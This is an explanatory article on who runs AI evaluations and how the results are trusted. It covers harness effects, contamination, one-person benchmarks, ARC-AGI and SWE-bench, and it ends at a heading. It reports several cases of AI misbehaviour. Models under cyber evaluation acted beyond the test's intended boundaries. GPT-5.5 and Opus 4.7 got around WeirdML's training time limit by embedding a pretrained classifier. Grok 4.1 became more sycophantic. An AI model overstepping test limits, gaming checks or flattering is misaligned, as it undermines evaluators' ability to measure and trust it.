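# Independent and community-run AI evaluations: who runs them, who pays, and when they are trusted

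## What makes an AI evaluation independent

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, test their own products before and after release, and outsiders test them too. Buyers use the results to choose a model, labs use them to decide whether a model is safe to release, and legislators have begun to write them into law. Few of these users could repeat a test themselves, so they have to judge a result partly by who produced it and on what terms.

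Outside evaluators come in several kinds:

- single researchers who write and pay for their own tests
- university groups
- volunteer coalitions that maintain shared testing code or records of results
- specialist nonprofits and companies, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular
- government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)
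- independent verification organisations, which a state designates or licenses to check AI systems against set criteria

The specialists and the government institutes are still few, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside evaluators as dependent on the goodwill of the companies they assess.

### How a score comes about

Most published comparisons of models are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used one, consists of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. To run it, an evaluator needs a harness, which is the code that gives the model each task and any tools the task requires, then collects the model's answers. A small program finds the chosen letter in each reply and compares it with the key, and the score is the share of correct answers. In a programming benchmark, the harness lets the model edit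 files and run commands over many steps, and automatic tests then check whether the resulting program works. When answers are free text, a second model often marks them.

Every one of these steps involves choices. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond each worded the instructions differently. The libraries' default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's replies are) ranged from 0 to 1. These choices matter little on a simple test. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for one open model, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance because the test has only 198 questions. The choices matter much more when the model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11%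 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

Even the computer a test runs on can affect the score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, with the same harness and tasks, changing only the computing resources available. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let the model succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. Top models on such rankings are often only a few points apart, and Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

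Two honest evaluators can publish different scores for one model because they used different set-ups. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the right set-up depends on the claim being made. To rank models, an evaluator should hold tasks, scoring and budget fixed and choose one common harness, or a small set of them, in advance. To find out how much a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest set-up a skilled user could put together, and treat the score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off.

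A score can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. Models learn from enormous collections of text, which can easily include the items of a public benchmark. Contamination inflates a model's score because the model can recall an answer without working it out. A model with a web browser can similarly raise its score by looking up answers during the test.

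Evaluators usually try to prevent models from being trained on test questions by keeping a secret set of them, called a holdout set. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends keeping questions, answers or both private for this reason. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a programme that tests volunteered models on data it never releases, beginning with image analysis. Outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, though. The evaluator must also send the questions to whichever company hosts the model, and Epoch AI notes that a lab's own service often has weaker data-security guarantees than a third party's.

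Keeping a test's questions private does not necessarily make it measure the right thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of six labs and 51 groups of customers, and compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matched best. Moving from public tests to private holdouts narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden items rewarded. A simulation can only suggest hypotheses and is not evidence about real markets, but this one is a useful caution against treating secrecy as proof of quality.

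Labs publish many evaluation scores in system cards, which are released with models and report their tests and safeguards. The lab writes the card and chooses what to include, and most of the evaluations in these cards are internal.

### Five roles

Labs largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An evaluation can be divided into five roles: writing the test, running it, paying for it, holding the answers, and deciding what to publish. A lab may fill all, some or none of these roles.

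Suppose a lab wants to show how well its new model handles tax law. It could write 400 questions itself, download a set that a university's accounting department has already put online, or pay that department to write a new one. The department could also get a grant from a foundation and test the model without asking anyone for permission.

| Role | Lab's own test | Public test, run by the lab | Commissioned test | Grant-funded test |
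|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | Lab | University | University | University |
| Running it | Lab | Lab | University | University |
| Paying for it | Lab | University for the writing, lab for the run | Lab | Foundation |
| Holding the answers | Lab | Anyone | University and lab | University |
| Deciding what to publish | Lab | Lab | University, after the lab's review | University |

In the public test, the lab picks the harness and can withhold a poor score, though the university's name on the test makes it easy to mistake for independent. In the commissioned test, the university does all the work, but the lab that commissioned it has a copy of the answers and reads the findings first. The grant is the only arrangement of the three in which the lab controls none of the five roles, but the lab still supplies the model and can restrict the account the university uses to reach it.

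*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and report their findings without undue influence from the lab or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests in practice and have the means to keep going over time. The paper separates authority over design (who decides what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computing power, data, money and model access). Under this framework, a philanthropic grant counts as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, while free credits from a company count only in part because the company can withdraw them.

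In a study of twelve African evaluation projects, groups that controlled the design of an evaluation but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definition of independence, which requires the ability to run tests. For example, in a 2025 joint exercise among government institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running a model. Its staff were credited as co-authors, but co-authorship did not enable them to repeat the evaluation or challenge it with results from their own runs.

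### The case for letting labs test their own models

A lab knows its model better than outsiders do and has the computing power to test it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work.

The argument is strongest for elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. A poor test can make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant context as an interaction grows. An outsider who left compaction out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This should make outside results more accurate, but it also gives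 OpenAI some influence over how outsiders run their tests. Anthropic also points out that a lab can reserve machines for its evaluations to shield them from busy periods, which outside evaluators cannot easily do.

Testing can also be dangerous. Some evaluations use versions of a model with lowered safeguards, and detailed results can serve as instructions for misuse. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models under cyber evaluation acted beyond the intended boundaries of the test. These incidents are a reason to require strict security from anyone who handles such models, but they do not show that a lab would have contained the models better. Outsiders can even be better placed than labs to do secret work, because governments hold classified knowledge of weapons that labs lack. The Frontier Model Forum names classified fields among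 those where outside help is most useful.

There is also some evidence that labs report their scores accurately. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for one leading model from each of eight labs with its own results and found no statistically significant differences. The largest gap in a lab's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 69.8% according to Meta and 67% in Epoch AI's runs. Epoch AI's figure had a standard error of 2.8 points, so Meta's score would have had to be about 5.5 points higher than Epoch AI's to differ significantly. The comparison could therefore detect gross inflation but would miss a modest amount, and it covered only one simple benchmark.

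What, then, do labs want outsiders for? The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation.** The assessor checks the lab's own work, by re-running its tests, by examining whether they measure what they should, or by following the reasoning from the results to the claim that a model is safe.
- **Robustness.** The assessor brings different methods of its own choosing, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the lab's conclusions survive.
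- **Supplementation.** The assessor lends expertise or staff that the lab is short of, for instance in biosecurity, and designs tests for the lab's internal use.

These kinds of assessment differ a good deal in independence. A robustness assessor writes the test and runs it. Supplementation is closer to consultancy and, according to the report, is less about checking the lab's claims. In each case, the lab decides when to call in an assessor and how deep the work should go.

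### The case against

A lab can publish accurate scores and still give a misleading picture, because it chooses which tests to run, which settings to use, and which results to release.

The choice of tests affects what people can learn from an evaluation. A lab that stands to gain from a favourable result has a reason to choose tests its model does well on, and a good score doesn't show which other tests the model would have done badly on. Drawing on earlier research, Kalkar and colleagues add that current evaluations focus on the capabilities of text models and neglect what happens when people use them and the wider effects on society.

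Settings are harder to see from outside. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that the results for the Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score had passed Epoch AI's check, but each score can be reproducible even when no single model achieved all of them. Evaluators can also inflate a score unintentionally, by adjusting prompts and settings on the same questions that produce the final score. NAAIMES calls failure to separate tuning questions from scoring questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Outside evaluators can make this mistake too, but a lab has more reason to overlook it.

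Unreported results are the hardest to detect. Epoch AI could check only the scores that existed. One of the eight was missing because Mistral had not reported a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Dave and colleagues consider selective reporting normal enough to include in their simulation, where a model's published score can rise but never fall.

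Using an outside evaluator does not remove these problems if the evaluator depends on the lab. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations typically happen because a lab opts in or commissions and pays for them. A firm that needs the lab's next contract has a motive to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues also note that labs have reportedly limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very fast work.

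### Who should write which test

Neither side of this argument is right for every kind of test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford working paper, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) try to divide the work of developing tests, the only stage they consider, among four routes. A government institute can develop a test alone, which offers security and independence but costs a lot and does little to build up other evaluators. It can also work with contracted experts, which adds specialist knowledge but requires coordination. Public bodies, foundations or labs can give grants to third parties, who are freer to experiment and to replicate one another's work, but with less quality control. Finally, the lab can develop the test itself, which is cheap and draws on its expertise but creates a conflict of interest.

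Thurnherr and colleagues list eight criteria for choosing among the routes, though their abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgent it is, and how much it matters that the test's developer truly wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily others can verify that the test works. They first ask who is capable of developing the test, then which of those candidates would be quickest and which are independent enough, given how serious the risk is.

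For example, a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified data and deep access to the model, so they assign it to government institutes. A study of how much a model helps a novice with unclassified biology needs subject expertise but no classified data or special access, so they would fund several third parties to do it and perhaps also require labs to develop tests that others can verify.

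The scheme is reasoned advice that nobody has tested against outcomes. Its most useful idea is the role it gives to verification. If a public body could detect a faulty test, the test writer's conflict of interest would do less damage, and a lab's expertise would be easier to use. But verification requires information that both labs and outside evaluators have shared sparingly.

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, set out what an evaluation report should state. An audit card, their proposed format, justifies the choices behind the evaluation and declares its assumptions and limits. It covers six matters:

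- who the evaluators are, with their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the result will go out of date
- how they ran the test and how to interpret the scores
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how they were selected and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how others can ask for corrections

They then scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average score was 1.25 for describing what was tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how evaluators were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on this last item, including all seven from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes. The three that gave some came from Google and Cohere, both labs. The omission is not very serious when a lab tests its own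 model, since the reader can guess who paid, but it matters more for outside evaluators.

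## Benchmarks built and paid for by one person

One person can write a benchmark, run it on each new model and publish the scores without asking any lab for permission. The lab's only role is to sell access to its model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. WeirdML, EQ-Bench and Aider polyglot all began this way, and researchers and labs now cite their scores. ARC-AGI also began with a single author, and a foundation now supports it.

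### WeirdML

Håvard Tveit Ihle built WeirdML to test whether language models can do machine learning on data they have never seen. The model gets a description of the data and some sample code, and writes a program that learns from the training examples and predicts the answers for a test set. Ihle's system runs the program and sends back its accuracy and any error messages. The model can then revise its program, with up to five submissions in total. Each program can run for up to two minutes on one old graphics card, so the model has to find a method that suits the data.

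The data are odd on purpose. In one task, the program gets the coordinates of 512 points, some of which trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star while the rest are noise, and has to name the shape. In another, it has to work out who won a chess game between beginners from the list of moves. Ihle deletes the last move in half of the games so that a program can't just look at who moved last.

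The score for a run is the best accuracy among its five submissions. According to WeirdML's page, Ihle usually does five runs per task, averages their scores, and averages the results over 17 tasks. Six of the tasks are public, and Ihle discloses only the names of the newer ones.

WeirdML started as a side project. In the comments under the launch post, *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, Ihle estimated that the work had taken two to four full-time weeks, spread over about two months, and that the API bill was probably less than $200. The computing hardware belonged to Ihle's employer, which gave no dedicated funding. Ihle expected API costs to grow tenfold, mostly because the newest models were much more expensive to run, and asked readers for help. METR now pays the API costs, while Ihle still writes the tasks, runs them, holds the answers and decides what to publish.

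The best-known user of the results is Epoch AI, which uses them in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59, including WeirdML, Aider polyglot and two versions of ARC-AGI, but not EQ-Bench.

WeirdML still has no measured human scores to compare the models with, because Ihle could not afford to pay people to do the tasks. For *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, Ihle had four AI models guess how long a typical AI researcher would need for each task, and used the guesses to estimate the length of task that each tested model could complete half the time. That length rose from about 24 minutes of human work for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ihle's own guesses for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower than the AI models' guesses. Adjusting for this cuts the 38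 hours by a similar factor but only changes the doubling time from 4.8 to 5.7 months, so the growth rate is more believable than the number of hours, as Ihle also points out.

### EQ-Bench and Aider polyglot

Sam Paech's EQ-Bench 3 tests emotional intelligence. In most scenarios the model plays a part in a difficult conversation, such as a family conflict or an argument at work, and explains what it and the other people are thinking and feeling. In others it analyses a transcript. There is no answer key, so a judge model, by default Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, scores each transcript against a list of criteria. It also compares transcripts from two models and decides which is better and by how much. The public ranking uses these comparisons, converted into Elo ratings like those of chess players. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, a round of scoring costs about $1.50 and the comparisons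 cost $10–20, but the comparisons separate the best models much more clearly.

Paul Gauthier makes Aider, an open-source tool that lets a language model edit a programmer's files. His benchmark, Aider polyglot, tests how well models work inside it. It replaced an older test of 133 Python exercises, which had become too easy. The leading model had solved 112 of them, and each new record came from solving one or two more. For the new test, Gauthier had seven models attempt all 697 exercises in six programming languages on Exercism, a site where people practise coding, and kept the 225 that three or fewer models solved (Aider, 2024). A model that fails an exercise sees the results of the automatic tests and gets a second attempt.

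This selection rule was slightly unfair to the seven models, because it favored exercises that most of them had failed. OpenAI's o1, the first leader, was not one of the seven and scored 61.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was, scored 45.3%, and the selection rule may explain part of that gap. The effect matters less for later models, since none of them were used in the selection.

| | WeirdML | EQ-Bench 3 | Aider polyglot |
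|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Håvard Tveit Ihle | Sam Paech | Paul Gauthier |
| Size | 17 tasks | 45 scenarios | 225 exercises |
| Marking | Accuracy on hidden labels | AI judge | Automatic tests |
| Usual number of runs | 5 per task | 1 by default | 1 |
| Are the items public? | Six tasks only | Yes | Yes |

Labs have used some of these benchmarks to promote new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported GPT-5's 88% score on Aider polyglot in its second paragraph. Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) featured EQ-Bench 3 and Paech's creative writing benchmark. xAI ran the official EQ-Bench code itself with the prescribed judge, and said it was working with the benchmark's author to add its results to the public ranking.

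When a lab runs someone else's test, the maintainer's own results are a useful check. OpenAI's table lists o3 at 79.6% on Aider polyglot, the same score as on Aider's leaderboard. But it lists o4-mini at 58.2%, while Gauthier had measured 72.0% four months earlier, also with high reasoning effort and the same edit format. The difference is about 31 exercises, too many to be chance, so the set-ups must have differed. This matters to customers because the 71.6% OpenAI reported for its new GPT-5 mini was a big improvement on its own figure for o4-mini, but no improvement on Gauthier's.

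### Mistakes that nobody else catches

A benchmark with one author may never have a second person check its answers. Errors are common even in well-funded benchmarks. Epoch AI reports an error rate of 43% in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. If 5 answers in a 100-question key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and the leading models' scores start to depend on whether they make the same mistakes as the author.

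Ihle and Gauthier largely avoid this problem by not writing answers by hand. In the WeirdML shapes task, the correct label comes from the program that draws the shape, and the results of the chess games are already recorded. Gauthier uses exercises and tests that many human learners have already worked through. The risk is greater for someone who writes questions from scratch. For *HardML* (2025), Pricope, an independent engineer, spent six months writing 100 multiple-choice questions about data science and machine learning. The obvious remedy is to pay another expert to answer the questions without seeing the key, then look into every disagreement. Paying a reward for each error found would also help, though only for public questions.

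The documentation for these benchmarks can also contain mistakes. WeirdML's page gives average scores over 17 tasks but elsewhere mentions 6 old tasks and 13 new ones, which makes 19. Ihle may have dropped two tasks without updating the text. EQ-Bench's website and code documentation name different statistical methods for calculating the ratings. Neither mistake shows that a score is wrong, but a second reader would probably have caught both.

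When one person runs a benchmark, that person alone decides which results count. In a 2026 experiment, Ihle gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 a coding agent that could explore the training data before submitting anything. Both models got around the two-minute limit on training by training a classifier in advance and pasting the result into their submission as a long string of characters. Opus 4.7 did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. Ihle decided that the method broke no rule and probably made little difference, and let the scores stand. Someone else might have ruled differently. But a maintainer working alone can always be open about such decisions, and WeirdML's write-up describes the method and gives the number of tasks, so readers can disagree.

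### Few questions and few runs

Small benchmarks produce uncertain scores. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right on a test the size of HardML. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the author had drawn a different 100 questions of the same kind. It is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 50% to 70%.

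Suppose a second model scores 65%. If the two models had answered different sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 6.8 points. The gap would be 5 points plus or minus 13, so the second model could be clearly better, equally good or somewhat worse.

Giving both models the same questions helps because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Only the questions on which they differ affect the gap. Suppose both models get the same 55 questions right and the same 30 wrong, the second model alone gets another 10 right, and the first alone gets another 5. The standard error of the gap falls to about 3.8 points, and the interval to plus or minus 7.5. The interval is much narrower at no extra cost, but it is still too wide to show which model is better.

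A 5-point gap on 100 shared questions cannot pass the usual 5% test of significance if each model has answered each question only once. The gap is strongest evidence when the second model gets everything right that the first does, plus five more. If the models were equally good, each of those five questions would be a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way one time in 16, or about 6%. With the pattern of answers in the example, a 5-point gap would need about 230 shared questions to pass. If the models answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 720.

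Repeating the test is cheaper than writing more questions, but it solves a different problem. In October 2026, Amplifying, a website that tracks prices, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each question takes 1,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, a run of 100 questions costs about $10, and four more runs cost about $41. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave July prices of $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, which would make the same runs cost two and a half times as much.

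How much the extra runs reduce the standard error depends on the model. If it has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, five runs cut the error from 4.9 points to 2.2. Extra runs don't reduce the error at all if the model always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 40 wrong, because all the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Real models fall between these two cases. More questions always help, but at Pricope's pace it would take well over a year to write 230.

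Costs are higher when a model works over many steps. On the regular version of WeirdML, one run of one task costs about $2.60 with GPT-5.5, so five runs of all 17 tasks cost about $220. Halving the uncertainty caused by variation between runs would take four times as many runs and cost nearly $900 for one model. In the coding-agent experiment, two runs of the 17 tasks cost $179 for GPT-5.5 and $305 for Opus 4.7. The two Opus runs scored 85.3% and 90.5%. They differed only in how the model submitted its code, and Ihle says it is unclear whether the difference in scores is significant.

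Limited budgets also make scores least precise for the most expensive models. Ihle ran o3-pro, Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4.5 only twice per task, and never ran o1-pro because it cost too much. Gauthier's leaderboard is based on single runs, which in December 2024 cost from $0.34 for a DeepSeek model to $186.50 for o1. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took first place with 64.9%, completing 146 exercises against 144 for a pairing of DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

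The maintainers can at least show how uncertain their scores are. Ihle and Paech publish 95% intervals, and Gauthier gives the date, command, cost and code version for each run so others can repeat it. But the intervals on WeirdML's main chart cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks. They indicate whether a model would score about the same if Ihle tested it again, but not how it would do on 17 other odd tasks. Ihle's intervals for the time-horizon estimates do account for the choice of tasks, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 22 to 62 hours.

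### One AI judge

Claude Sonnet 3.7 marks everything in EQ-Bench, so any bias it has affects every score. Adding scenarios and runs makes the ranking more stable but doesn't remove that bias.

The best-known bias of AI judges is a preference for their own writing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured it in 20 widely used models and found that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more. Replacing EQ-Bench's judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a newer model therefore might not help. Splitting the judgement into several dimensions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. EQ-Bench may already benefit from this, because its judge compares answers on eight dimensions, including empathy, depth of insight and social dexterity. But the judge comes from Anthropic, whose models also appear in the ranking.

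Judges also tend to favour long answers and an authoritative tone. *The Comparative Trap* (2025) found that these biases are worse when a judge compares two answers directly than when it marks each one alone. This is a problem for Paech, because EQ-Bench relies on direct comparison to separate the top models well. Paech cuts long answers down before the judge compares them, which addresses length but not tone. *The Comparative Trap* proposes that the judge assess each answer separately before comparing them, which reduced the bias in its tests.

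Labs increasingly train their models with AI judges too. xAI says it used advanced reasoning models to score Grok 4.1's responses during training, to improve its style and personality. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the model then took the top places on EQ-Bench 3 but also became more sycophantic. Both results could come from a model that really is more perceptive. They are also what one would expect from a model that has learnt to please AI judges, and the EQ-Bench score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

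Paech's documentation lists reliance on a single judge as the first limitation, and anyone can rerun the test with a different one. Paech also built Judgemark, which tests judges by having them mark creative writing by 19 models against 36 criteria. The results table in EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* has columns for a judge's bias towards its own work and towards models from the same family. The next step would be to use a panel of judges from several companies, with no judge marking its own company's models, and to have people mark a sample of the transcripts. A panel multiplies the cost of judging, but at $10–20 per model that is affordable, whereas human markers would cost far more.

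### Taste, money and succession

Whoever writes the tasks decides what counts as ability. WeirdML rewards clever use of small datasets because Ihle wanted tasks that require thought instead of a standard recipe. EQ-Bench reflects Paech's idea of a good response to a distressed person, which the documentation does not present as an absolute definition of emotional intelligence. Gauthier selected tasks more mechanically, taking problems from Exercism and choosing which to keep based on which ones the seven models failed, which leaves less room for personal preference. An author can also invite tasks from other people, though this makes the benchmark somewhat less coherent. Readers can guard against one person's taste by looking at many benchmarks together, since it has little influence on an index built from 59 of them.

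Readers also need to know whether the maintainer gets anything from the labs or has something to sell. Free usage is especially worrying because a lab can give it quietly. Ihle handles this well by thanking METR for the API costs at the top of WeirdML's page. Aider's leaderboard shows what each run cost but not who paid. A few entries, such as an experimental Gemini model, show a cost of zero, which may just mean that the model was free for everyone during a preview. A short note beside each score naming who paid would make this clear.

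The benchmark's name shows Gauthier's interest in the Aider tool. That interest gives him little reason to favour one lab, since Aider works with models from all of them, but it does affect what the benchmark measures. Models have to write their changes in a format that Aider can read, so a model that programs well but handles the format badly loses points. Gauthier reports how often each model gets the format right, so readers can see when this has happened. In one test of a ChatGPT model from March 2025, only 64.4% of the exercises were free of formatting errors.

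The most serious weakness of a one-person benchmark may be that the person can stop. cecli, a community-run offshoot of Aider, describes the original as "painfully slow in receiving updates". In June 2026, Steel.dev's copy of the Aider leaderboard still had GPT-5 in first place, ten months and several generations of models after its release. Gauthier may have stopped adding the leading models, although someone else's copy isn't proof of that. If so, the gap would also affect Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page, which takes its data straight from his leaderboard.

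Open code makes it possible for someone else to take over a benchmark, and Aider's exercises and EQ-Bench's scenarios are both public. WeirdML would be harder to take over because its tasks are secret. If Ihle were the only person who had them, they would be lost when Ihle stopped. Ihle could guard against this at no cost by leaving a sealed copy with a university or with Epoch AI. EQ-Bench also depends on its judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7. If Anthropic withdraws that model, Paech will have to mark every model again with a new judge or accept that old and new ratings are not comparable.

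### What one person does well

Speed is the clearest advantage. Gauthier's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are dated 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released the model. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, called the benchmark one of his favourites, partly because Gauthier tests new models so quickly. Runs don't need a committee's approval, and labs have no contractual right to read the findings first.

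A person with no sponsor can also publish results without having to please anyone. In Ihle's coding-agent experiment, for example, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 84.9% to 76.4% on the regular version of WeirdML, but the two were practically level with the coding agents, at 88.3% and 87.9%. Ihle published both sets of results, although OpenAI would have preferred to advertise the first and Anthropic the second.

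Even self-funded benchmarks depend on the labs, which decide who can use their models. Ihle could not include the full version of o1 at launch because OpenAI had not yet opened it to customers at Ihle's level of spending. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is permanently missing because Google no longer offers it.

Strange tasks are also valuable because a lab has little reason to prepare its models for Ihle's shuffled image fragments, especially when most of the tasks are secret, but every reason to prepare them for famous benchmarks. This protection weakens as a benchmark becomes known, because the fame that makes it useful to the public also gives labs a reason to train for it. One reader of Ihle's launch post objected that any new benchmark speeds up AI development by giving labs something to compete over and boast about. Ihle replied that people outside the main labs need a clear picture of what the models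 can do, but conceded that the benchmark might encourage such work, though that was not the intention. ARC-AGI has become the most famous benchmark that began with one author.

### ARC-AGI: from one author to a foundation

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that a test of intelligence should measure how well a system learns something new, because enough practice can produce high skill at almost any fixed task. He designed the puzzles to need very little knowledge of the world and kept some of them secret from the start.

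In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a public competition with more than $1 million in prize money. A nonprofit foundation that accepts donations took over the work in 2025. The organisers use two hidden sets of puzzles. They test competition entries on a fully private set, using machines with no internet connection, so the puzzles never leave their control. Commercial models run only on the labs' own servers, so the organisers test them on a "semi-private" set and accept some risk of leaks. If a lab trained on the semi-private puzzles, the private set would be unaffected.

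The foundation also runs models itself and publishes verified scores along with the cost of each run. This arrangement addresses most of the weaknesses of a one-person benchmark, because several people can check the puzzles, the organisation can continue if its founder loses interest, and a lab can't choose which of its runs to report. But the foundation has still taken part in the labs' publicity. In December 2024, the ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt appeared in an OpenAI broadcast to announce that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained that model on part of the public training puzzles. The rules allow this, and Chollet disclosed it, but the puzzles were therefore no longer an unfamiliar kind of task for the model.

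A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. That August, GPT-5 scored 10% on it and 66% on the original. By June 2026, the best scores that Epoch AI listed were 96% on ARC-AGI-2 and 99% on the original, so neither version can separate the leading models any longer. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation previewed in July 2025, replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. One person working in the evenings would struggle to write a new kind of test every year or two, which is probably the best reason for a successful benchmark to become an institution.

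## SWE-bench, a university benchmark that the labs adopted

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix real problems in existing software. A group at Princeton University led by Carlos Jimenez and John Yang released it in October 2023, and it became the coding score that labs advertised most. In 2024 OpenAI paid software developers to weed out its faulty tasks, and in 2026 OpenAI stopped using the cleaned-up version. The university group keeps a public ranking, but the scores in launch announcements come from the labs' own runs.

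### From a bug report to a score

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Users report bugs or request features in written posts called issues. A programmer with a solution proposes changes to the code in a pull request, often with new tests to show that the changes work. If the project's maintainers accept the changes, they merge them into the project.

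To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, and the harness applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if the patched code passes every test that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and every test that passed both before and after that fix. The second group shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The score is the share of tasks solved.

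One task comes from Sphinx, a program that turns comments in code into documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. The researchers gave the issue, along with the files that the human fix had changed, to a version of Meta's Code Llama they had trained for this kind of work. The model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on, whereas the human fix checked the setting first. The model's version failed one of the project's tests, which produces documentation with the setting off, so the task counted as unsolved.

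The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The harness was part of the difficulty, because the models couldn't explore the code themselves. A search program chose which files to show them, and with a limit of 27,000 tokens it missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When the researchers supplied the files that the human fix had changed, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. They could afford to run GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the tasks.

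A lack of money also shaped the scoring. OpenAI had paid people to write the tests for HumanEval, an earlier coding benchmark. "We didn't have that kind of money," Yang said in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), so the group looked for tests that already existed. This made the benchmark cheap and realistic, but programmers had written each test to check one particular fix. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution, and this later became the benchmark's main weakness.

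### Why the labs took it up

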